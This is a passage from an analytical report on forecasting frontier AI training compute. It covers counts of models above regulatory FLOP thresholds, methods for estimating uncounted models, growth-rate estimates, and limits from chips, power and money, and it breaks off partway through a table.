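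Compute estimates for well-known models can also come late. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported only "a few models" above 10^25 FLOP, although developers had already released more than a dozen of the models on the June 2025 list, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B. Either Epoch AI hadn't yet made the estimates or it hadn't updated the page. A forecaster who used "a few" as the baseline would have started far too low.

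### The count above 10^25 FLOP

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | Kumar and Manning, from Epoch AI's notable models |
| October 2024 | "a few" | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 24 | Kumar and Manning, from Epoch AI's list |
| April 2025 | 30 | Kumar and Manning, from an Epoch AI update |
| June 2025 | 33 | Epoch AI |

The figure for the end of 2024 seems to have gone down, although with reporting lag one would expect it to rise as Epoch AI found more models from that year. Only 21 of the 33 models on the June 2025 list have release dates in 2024 or earlier.

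Part of the difference may come from the date of the older count. In the April 2025 update, the total was 30, including six new models from the previous two months, so the count was 24 in about mid-February 2025. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is on the list, earlier that month. This accounts for one of the three missing models. Epoch AI may have lowered its estimates for the other two and moved them to the group of 22 that it can't rule out, but that is a guess.

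The pace of releases is uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI put the 2024 average at roughly two models a month above the threshold, or about 24 in the year. The list has 17 models from 2024, or 1.4 a month, and 12 from the first half of 2025, or about two a month.

The June 2025 list of 33 models appears to be the latest detailed count, but it was 16 months old by October 2026 and is almost certainly out of date. At two new models a month, the total would have reached about 65 by then, though this extrapolation would be too low if releases have sped up.

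Counts of models above 10^26 FLOP are small enough for a single revision to matter. Kumar and Manning reported two publicly available models in April 2025. The June list also has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so one of the two models counted in April must have dropped below the threshold or lost its compute estimate.

### Adding up probabilities

All of these counts treat a model as either above the threshold or below it. This is reasonable for Grok-3, which would stay above 10^25 FLOP even if its estimate were 40 times too high, but much less so for the six models on the list with estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster can instead calculate an expected count by giving each model a probability of being above the threshold and adding up the probabilities.

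If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the probability for one model is:

p = Φ(ln(E / T) / σ)

E is the estimate, T the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the error on the log scale. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Suppose the 90% range runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so that σ = ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.42. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 0.53 standard deviations below the EU threshold and has about a 30% chance of exceeding it. A model estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is 0.43 standard deviations above the threshold and has about a 67% chance.

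If ten models have an estimate of 8 × 10^24 and five have an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25, the ordinary count is 5, but the expected count is 10 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.67, or about 6.3. The expected count is higher because, on average, 3 of the ten models estimated below the threshold are actually above it, while only about 1.7 of the five estimated above it are actually below. If ten models were estimated above the threshold and five below, the ordinary count would be too high instead.

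The probabilities also show how far the count could be from its expected value. If the errors are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the models, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 here and a 90% range of roughly 3 to 9. Errors with a common cause would widen the range without changing the expected count. For example, if all 15 estimates came from the same benchmark method and it overestimated compute by half, all 15 models would be below the threshold.

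Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes compute figures for 25. If each figure has a 90% range of a factor of three either way, the expected number of these above the threshold is about 21, and most of the reduction comes from the six models closest to it. The other eight have no figure, and giving each a 90% chance of being above the threshold adds about 7. Epoch AI can't rule out another 22 models, and giving these an average chance of 20% adds 4.4, for a total of between 32 and 33. The total is about 30 if that average is 10% and about 37 if it is 40%. The 90% and 20% chances are only assumptions, but the results suggest that 33 was a reasonable central figure for June 2025 and that the 22 uncertain models could move it by several in either direction.

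This method assumes that the error range describes where the true value is likely to be, given the estimate. Some estimates are better described as the true value plus random error, and the same numbers then lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose ten models really used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and five really used 1.2 × 10^25, so the true count is 5. Random errors of the same size would put an average of 6.3 estimates above the threshold. The ordinary count would already be too high on average, and adding up probabilities around each estimate would raise it further.

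Errors in compute estimates push more models up across a threshold than down, because small models usually outnumber large ones. To correct for this, the forecaster has to start from the general distribution of model sizes and move each estimate towards more common sizes before calculating the probability that the model is above the threshold. Estimates from benchmark scores probably need this correction more than estimates from published parameter counts and dataset sizes, which have little random error.

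### Estimating the models on no list

Probabilities help only with models that someone has already found. Biologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

Two lists of AI models can take the place of the two catches:

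N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The estimated total is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of models on both. Suppose a search of leaderboards finds 20 models, a search of news reports finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The leaderboard search found 12 of the 15 models in the news, or 80%, so its 20 models should be about 80% of the total. That gives a total of 25. The two lists together contain 23 different models, which leaves about two that neither search found.

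The method works only if being on one list doesn't change a model's chance of being on the other. This is rarely true for AI models, because famous models are more likely to be on both lists. Suppose there are 40 models, 20 famous and 20 obscure, and two searches each find 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list has 20 models, and on average 16.4 are on both. Together the searches find 23.6 models and miss 16.4, but the formula gives a total of 24.4, which implies that they missed fewer than one.

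Rahman and colleagues found an overlap of this kind when they searched for models above 10^23 FLOP. Their searches of scholarly literature and bibliographies turned up no model that their other methods hadn't already found. We can infer very little about obscure models from this overlap, although the logic of capture-recapture would imply that the other methods had found nearly everything. Highly cited papers tend to describe models from well-funded labs, and those models also do well on leaderboards. The team found many unfamiliar Chinese models as soon as they searched in Chinese on Baidu, China's main search engine.

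Lists can also overlap too little. An English-language search and a Chinese-language search cover partly different developers. If they find 20 and 10 models with only 2 in common, the formula gives a total of 100, even if hardly any models exist beyond the 28 found. Researchers who use a second source only to look for models missing from the first, as Rahman and colleagues did with two Chinese leaderboards, can't calculate the overlap unless they also record which models in the second source they already had.

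Applying the formula separately to famous and obscure models, or to each country, removes some of the bias. In the example of 40 models, this would give the right answer on average, but the expected overlap among the obscure models is only 0.2. Most real searches would therefore find no overlap among them, and the formula would require dividing by zero. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but they need more models than there are near the frontier.

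The notifications that providers must send to the Commission would make a better second list, because the duty to notify does not depend on how well known a model is. Their overlap with Epoch AI's list would be more believable, at least for models under the Commission's jurisdiction. A model that its developer neither announces nor reports would still be missing from both lists.

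## Choosing a growth rate for the largest training run

Published growth rates for training compute range from about 3.4x to 6.3x a year, partly because they measure different things. The gap matters within a few years. Starting from Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, growth of 3.4x a year puts the largest run at about 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027, while growth of 5x a year puts it at 2.7 × 10^28.

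### Fitting a line to past models

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line on a log scale. The usual way to estimate the growth factor is therefore log-linear regression, which fits a line to the logarithm of each model's training compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, and a sets the height of the line. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows each year, so the growth factor is g = 10^b. The best line minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

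As a small example, consider five models: GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020), GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25, March 2023), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5 × 10^25, December 2023), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26, February 2025) and Grok 4 (5 × 10^26, July 2025). A least-squares fit of log10 training compute against date has a slope of 0.65 per year, or growth of about 4.4x a year.

Models at either end of the period have the most influence on the slope, and data are scarcest at the recent end. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP in July 2026. Adding it to the five models would raise the growth factor to 4.7x. If the largest new model that month instead took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the growth factor would fall to 3.7x. Public data can't show which case is closer to the truth, so a fit can miss a change in growth over the past year or more.

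### Choices that change the slope

In a study of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute at the frontier had grown 5.3x a year since 2010. The 90% interval, from 4.9x to 5.7x, comes from bootstrapping, or refitting the trend to many random resamples of the data. The interval reflects the scatter of the models around the trend but not the choices the analyst made before fitting it.

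The estimated growth rate depends partly on the start year, because growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. From then until May 2024, it was about 4.2x a year. To check that the slowdown was real, Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line that bends once, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored 201 and the straight line 222, where lower is better. One possible explanation for the slowdown is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

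The 4.2x figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year, because they sit just before the bend and raise the fitted line there, which makes the slope after it shallower. If the line can jump at the bend as well as change slope, recent growth is 4.4x a year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8x without them. The estimates therefore range from 3.3x to 4.8x, depending on whether the fit includes these systems and whether it allows a jump.

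The estimated growth rate depends much more on how the analyst selects the frontier group than on how many models it includes. Growth since 2010 is between 5.2x and 5.4x a year for any group from the top five to the top twenty. Epoch AI's former rule, which defined large models as those well above the average of a two-year window, gives only 3.7x on the same data. The rate for all notable models is 4.1x.

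Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started small and caught up with the largest models in other fields around the time of GPT-3. For the ten largest language models, growth after mid-2020 was 5.0x a year, with an interval from 3.1x to 7.3x. Extending the 9.5x trend would assume that catch-up growth continues even though language models have already caught up.

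Growth estimates from short periods or small samples have very wide intervals. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, it grew 10.9x a year, and the interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x because there were only five models. Regression can therefore rarely show whether growth changed in the last year.

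### What the published rates measure

The lowest recent estimate from historical data is 3.5x a year, from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much computing a civilisation's energy could support. Sharma fitted a line through twelve chosen models, from AlexNet in 2012 to an estimate for 2026.

| Growth per year | What is growing | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1x | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
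| 4.4x | Notable models, in a separate fit | Since 2010 | Epoch AI |
| 5.3x | Ten largest models at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 4.2x | Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 5.0x | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 6.3x | Total training compute per year | 2017 to 2023 | Kumar and Manning |
| 3.5x | Twelve chosen models | 2012 to 2026 | Sharma |

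The estimate of 3.5x a year is weak evidence of a slowdown. Sharma calls the slope fragile and reports that leaving out one model, BERT-Large, raises it towards 4.2x. The first and last points alone, 10^17 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, imply about 4.8x a year. The last point is also low, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 was already higher in early 2025.

Kumar and Manning's 6.3x describes the sum of all training compute in a year. That sum can grow faster than the largest run if developers train more large models each year, so it is a poor growth factor for C₀. (Even in their own forecast of the total, they weight it against a second rate.)

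Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, gives the most current figure, which is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x and lists Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known run. Because the 5x figure is an average over six years, it would stay near 5x for some time after growth slowed.

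### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Growth in training compute comes from the inputs of the hardware formula. Epoch AI estimated how fast three of them had grown at the frontier since 2018:

- number of chips: 1.69x a year
- speed of each chip: 1.41x a year
- length of the run: 1.53x a year

The growth rates for chip count, run length and chip speed multiply to 3.6x a year, somewhat below the 4.2x for training compute over the same period. The gap arises because many models lack one or more of the three values. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation also rose by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had a utilisation figure.

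Run length is the one that has to stop growing first. A developer that starts later has less time before its deadline, but it can use a larger and faster cluster. Suppose the hardware a developer can get grows at a continuous rate r per year, and the developer can't change its hardware during a run. Starting at time s and finishing at a fixed date T yields

compute = H₀ × e^(rs) × (T − s)

where H₀ is the annual output of the hardware available at time zero. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives T − s = 1/r, so the best run length is one over the growth rate. If hardware grows 2.4x a year, r is ln 2.4 = 0.88 and the best length is about 14 months. If better training methods also tripled the value of each FLOP every year, r would be 1.97 and the best length about six months. Any longer run would be worse than waiting and starting later.

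Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a one-year limit on training runs. It finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 4.8x a year since 2020, while the compute the same hardware could have produced in exactly one year has grown only 3.2x a year. If both trends continue, the typical frontier run would last a full year by March 2029, and compute could then grow only as fast as hardware. Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for that date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. Allowing three-year runs moves the central date to 2031.

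The rate after that date may be lower than 3.2x a year. Only 19 of the 42 models had both a compute estimate and a duration, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows 2.4x a year. The limit has little effect on forecasts to 2028, but if growth fell from 4.8x to 3.2x a year in March 2029, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about half the compute that the unbroken trend implies.

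Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5x a year for training costs and 1.49x a year for chip performance per dollar. Multiplying these gives 5.2x a year, close to the growth in compute. On a log scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending.

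### Dean's forecast from the supply of chips

A forecaster can also start from how much hardware will exist, rather than from past models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does this for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e has the processing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Dean expects chip efficiency, the performance from a given area of chip, to improve 1.35x a year, in line with its history. He expects the area of AI chips produced each year to grow 1.65x a year. The bottlenecks are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. He expects raw capacity for both to double each year, but divides that growth by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. Multiplying the growth rates for efficiency and production gives growth of about 2.25x a year in the world's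 stock of AI compute.

The leading AI company's share of that stock also rises, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Dean estimates that the share grows 1.5x a year, which brings growth in the company's compute to 3.4x a year.

The largest training run may grow at a different rate, because the company also divides its compute between training, experiments and customers, and the length of its runs changes. Dean calculates each run in the scenario from all these factors. For one that ends in February 2026, he uses a world stock of 18 million H100e, a company share of 9% and a training share of 40%, which gives 648,000 H100e for the run. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, eight months of training comes to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

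| End of training | Projected training compute |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| December 2027 | 4 × 10^28 FLOP (including further training of the same model) |

The projected runs grow about 5.1x a year from May 2025 to March 2027, faster than Dean's 3.4x, mostly because the third run takes a full year. Growth then slows to 2.5x a year over the next nine months because the company moves compute into research. Using 3.4x as the growth factor for the largest run therefore does not reproduce Dean's forecast.

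The method also assigns all of the company's training compute to one model. By Dean's own estimate, OpenAI had about 10^27 FLOP of training compute in 2024, but its largest pretraining run that year used only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the same ratio held in later years, the largest single run would be about a third of each figure in the table.

### How Dean's forecast compares with 2026

The supply side of the forecast looks good so far. Dean projected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A November summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year. The same growth over 2026 would bring the stock to at least 39 million by December, and Dean projected 40 million. (The 2.6x is for 8-bit operations,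 so the match is only approximate.)

The leading AI companies' share of global compute may have risen faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Dean put their combined share at 11% at the end of 2024 and 43% at the end of 2027, and steady growth between those dates would give about 17% at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate close to the $40 billion that Dean projected for that year's leading company.

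Grok 4, the largest known training run as of July 2026, used half the compute that Dean projected for May 2025 and an eighth of the projection for February 2026. Developers have either completed larger runs that outsiders haven't been able to estimate, used their growing hardware for something else, or, more likely, done some of both. Extending a 5x-per-year trend from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, almost the same as Dean's projection for February 2026, but the agreement between these projections isn't evidence that anyone has trained such a model.

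### GPT-5 and the case for a slowdown

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known sign that developers may no longer be using their extra hardware for larger training runs. Each earlier GPT generation took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5 probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

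Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to more productive post-training. Most developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. The reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute to roughly a tenth and still match the old performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training, instead of $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the older kind of post-training.

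OpenAI could in principle have used these methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had while competing with Anthropic's coding models.

A smaller flagship can't lower the record for the largest run, and Grok 4 had come out only a month before GPT-5. But GPT-5 shows that a company with plenty of hardware may choose a smaller run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year. A forecast of the compute behind the best model would therefore need a very different growth factor from a forecast of the largest run.

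Epoch AI expected the larger trend to return. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up within eight months, and each further increase would then add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, whose score of 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index was the record until November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra took more compute than GPT-4.5, because better methods could have produced it without a larger run.

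Final training runs also have to share chips with experiments and with serving users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI analysed. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With 1.49 times the performance per dollar, the 2025 budget would buy about 2.7 times as much compute, so final runs could have grown 5x only by taking a larger share of the budget.

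Dean forecasts that training will fall from 40% of the leading company's compute in 2026 to 20% in late 2027, while experiments rise from 6% to 35%. If total compute grows 3.4x in a year while training's share halves, training compute grows only 1.7x.

Customers don't yet seem to be crowding out research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than paying customers. Dean's forecast for that year was 72%. Neither figure shows how much of that non-customer spending goes to the final training run of a single model.

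### Chips and data centres in 2026

The argument for continued growth is mostly about hardware. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a further slowdown since, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100e.

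If new capacity grows 2.5x a year and the largest run grows 5x, the run's share of world compute has to double every year, except to the extent that runs get longer. This can't go on forever, but the share still has room to grow. A run on 100,000 H100s, a plausible size for Grok 4, would have used about 1% of the 10 million H100e that Dean estimated for March 2025.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster than the world's stock. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with an estimated 1.5 million H100e. Running all of it for four months at 40% utilisation would produce about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times the estimate for Grok 4. Other companies also use the site, so a single training run is unlikely to get all of it.

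Planned sites suggest slower growth. The largest one that Epoch AI lists for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100e. Another 14 months of doubling every seven months would take the record to 6 million, whereas Hyperion would mean growth of about 2.2x a year. Since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, any new site that could beat Hyperion by then should already be under construction. Developers can exceed the capacity of one site by training across several, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

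### Power and money

Electricity probably won't stop the next doubling or two, but it makes 5x a year hard to sustain to the end of the decade. Four more years of 5x growth after Grok 4 would lead to a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in July 2029. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin chips, due to be in wide use by 2027, to do six times the work of an H100 for about 3.3 times the power. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size on Rubin chips would need almost 14 gigawatts for a full year. Today's largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and Dean expects the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts across all its operations at the end of 2027. With growth of 4x a year, the July 2029 run would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, and later chips would reduce that further.

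Funding the largest run also becomes difficult at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5x a year, it will reach about $21 billion in July 2028 and $75 billion in July 2029. The 2029 figure is nearly twice what Anthropic currently spends on all its compute in a year.

Companies can still raise their budgets for now. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If each dollar also buys 1.49x more performance each year, their total compute could grow between 4.5x and 6x a year, enough to support a 5x trend if the share for final runs held steady. But part of the money comes from the large cloud companies that build the data centres, which are running out of cash to reinvest. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending at Microsoft,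 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, draw on reserves or find outside investors.

### Different rates for different years

A single growth factor to 2030 is hard to defend because several of the limits apply only later. For the largest run up to the end of 2028, about 4x a year seems a reasonable central value. Company budgets would allow 5x or more. Planned data centres imply about 3x, if single sites grow 2.2x a year and runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, the more recent of Epoch AI's estimates for run length. A forecast should allow for both rates, as Epoch AI does in its model counts by using conservative and aggressive investment scenarios.

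From about 2029, growth of 2x to 3x a year is more plausible. Runs will be close to their maximum length by then, so growth will have to come from hardware, which currently grows about 2.5x a year, and from any further increase in one developer's share of it. Growth could be even slower. Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year after 2027. If efficiency still improves 1.35x a year, compute would grow about 1.7x a year for a developer whose share of new chips stays constant.

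If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4x a year from Grok 4 to the end of 2028 and 2.5x a year after that, it reaches about 4 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030. If it grows 5x a year throughout, it reaches 3.3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than eight times as much.

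## Counting models by dividing a total compute budget

Kumar and Manning project how much compute all AI work will use in a year, take the part that goes into training released models, and divide it among models of different sizes. This gives an estimate of how many smaller models developers will train alongside the largest one, which a growth rate for the largest run can't provide. They set the largest run as a fraction of the year's training compute, so its size also follows from the projected total.

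### The simulation

For each year from 2025 to 2028, the simulation goes through these steps:

1. Multiply the previous year's total AI compute by a growth factor with a median of 4.1.
2. Assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw a largest model share, usually between 0.05 and 0.5, and multiply the training compute by it to get the largest run.
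4. Draw an allocation gradient, k, between 0.9 and 1.1, and use it to split the training compute into budgets for different size bands.
5. Draw random models from each band until their combined compute reaches or passes the band's budget.
6. Count the models above each threshold and add them to those from earlier years.

Kumar and Manning run this 1,000 times and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the counts.

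The growth factor in the first step is a weighted average of two rates: 0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 = 4.1. The 6.3x is the historical growth in total training compute for notable models, and the 3.4x comes from Dean's hardware forecast. The paper gives the hardware forecast more weight because of that forecast's detailed analysis, but describes the weighting as subjective. Equal weights would give almost 4.9x.

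The simulation also adds random noise to the growth factor, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 90% of draws fall between 3.3x and 4.9x. This range is too narrow to reflect the disagreement between the growth rates being averaged. The historical rate of 6.3x has a quarter of the weight in the average, but it is more than four standard deviations above the median, so the simulation almost never draws a value that high.

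Kumar and Manning also take the training shares in the second step from Dean, but they consider his drop to 20% in late 2027 an aggressive scenario and use 30% for 2028.

### The allocation gradient

To divide the training compute by model size, the paper looks at how developers divided it from 2017 to 2023. In 2021, for example, models of up to 10^22 FLOP accounted for about 1% of the year's training compute, and models of up to 10^21 FLOP for about 0.1%. With both axes on a log scale, these cumulative shares lie close to a straight line in every year. The line moves to the right as models grow, so the paper measures each model's size relative to the largest model of its year:

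A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest, and A(m) is the share of training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. All models together account for 100% of the compute, so the line passes through A(1) = 1, and only its slope, k, is left to estimate. Historical values of k are spread fairly evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and the simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely.

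If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, the next band down gets 9%, and the one below that gets 0.9%. The 2023 data are close to this. The largest model was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top band got 1.22 × 10^26 of the total 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, or 90%. The next band got 8.6%. (The paper's table gives the percentages for the three smallest bands as a hundred times too low. The FLOP figures next to them work out at 1.0%, 0.11% and 0.011%.)

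If k is 1, each band contains about the same number of models, because the band below has a tenth of the compute budget and each of its models uses a tenth as much compute. If k is 0.9, a band gets only 7.9 times the compute of the band below it, which is enough for about four-fifths as many models. If k is 1.1, it gets 12.6 times the compute and has about a quarter more models.

### The largest model share

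The largest model share has varied much more than the gradient. ResNet-101, an image-recognition model, used about 78% of the training compute recorded for 2018. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, Google's language model Minerva 15% in 2022, and Gemini Ultra 37% in 2023. Kumar and Manning discard the 2018 value as an outlier and find the others fairly evenly spread between 10% and 50%. They reduce the lower bound to 5% because small shares strongly influence the results.

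For the forecast years, they also make it more likely that the largest run uses a small share of the year's training compute, because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently begun to do. They draw the logarithm of this share from a normal distribution, which gives a median share of 0.158 and puts about 95% of draws between 0.05 and 0.5. At most two developers can train at the largest scale if the share is 0.5, and up to twenty can if it is 0.05.

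For 2024, they set the largest run to the estimate for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, instead of sampling its share of the total compute budget. This helps explain why their range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is only 18 to 27. The true uncertainty is wider because the GPT-4o estimate is rough.

### Results to 2028

The table shows the median number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

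| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The totals are cumulative, so they include models that developers have since withdrawn. Each total covers models released by the end of that year, so the 2028 column is a forecast for the last day of 2028.

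The median model count for 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The increases get larger, but the total grows by a smaller factor each year (1.96, 1.71, 1.52 and 1.41). Kumar and Manning call this superlinear but subexponential growth, meaning faster than a straight line but slower than growth at a constant percentage rate.

### A short formula for the yearly count

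A short formula comes close to the simulation's medians and explains this pattern. It isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's assumptions when k is 1.

Let S be the year's training compute, M the largest run and s the largest model share, so that s = M/S. When k is 1, developers spend the same amount of compute on every equal step in model size. For models between x and x + dx FLOP, that amount is S × dx/M, or dx/s. Each of these models costs x, so there are dx/(s × x) of them. Adding them up from the threshold T to the largest run M gives the number of new models above the threshold that year:

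N ≈ ln(M / T) / s

To compare this with the simulation, we multiply the 2023 training total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP by 4.1 each year. We reduce the results for 2027 and 2028 by a quarter because the training share falls from 40% to 30%. The largest run is then 0.158 of each total. The published figures below are the differences between one year's median and the next.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New above 10^25, formula | New above 10^25, published | New above 10^26, formula | New above 10^26, published |
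|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| 2027 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 | 33 | 34 |

Adding the formula's counts to the simulation's 23 models at the end of 2024 gives 164 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, compared with the published median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives 82 and the simulation 81. The results are close enough that the formula can be used to see how each assumption affects the counts. Their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is right, because both calculations use the same assumptions.

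If the share stays fixed and the largest run grows by a factor g each year, ln(M/T) increases by ln g each year, so the yearly count rises linearly. With growth of 4.1x and a share of 0.158, developers release about nine more models above the threshold each year than the year before. The cumulative total therefore grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than exponentially. The lower training share reduces the 2027 count by about two models.

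Under these assumptions, even exponential growth in compute adds only a constant number of models to each year's count. Most of the extra compute makes models larger. The count would rise faster if the largest model share fell over time, since the compute would be spread over more models.

The 2028 figure for the largest run is about a third of what it would be if compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4 through the end of 2028. If the largest run were three times as large and its share stayed the same, developers would release only about seven more models above the threshold that year.

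The formula also has a version for other values of k:

N ≈ k / (s × (k − 1)) × (1 − (T / M)^(k − 1))

For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2028, this gives 64 new models if k is 0.9, 48 if k is 1, and 37 if k is 1.1. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run, all three values give between 14 and 15. The allocation gradient therefore matters mainly for thresholds far below the largest run.

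### Shares of 0.05 and 0.5

Kumar and Manning use shares of 0.05 and 0.5 to show why low values have such a large effect. Some of their worked tables contain errors in percentages or average sizes, so the figures here are recalculated with k = 1. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP in a year to train released models.

| | Share of 0.05 | Share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
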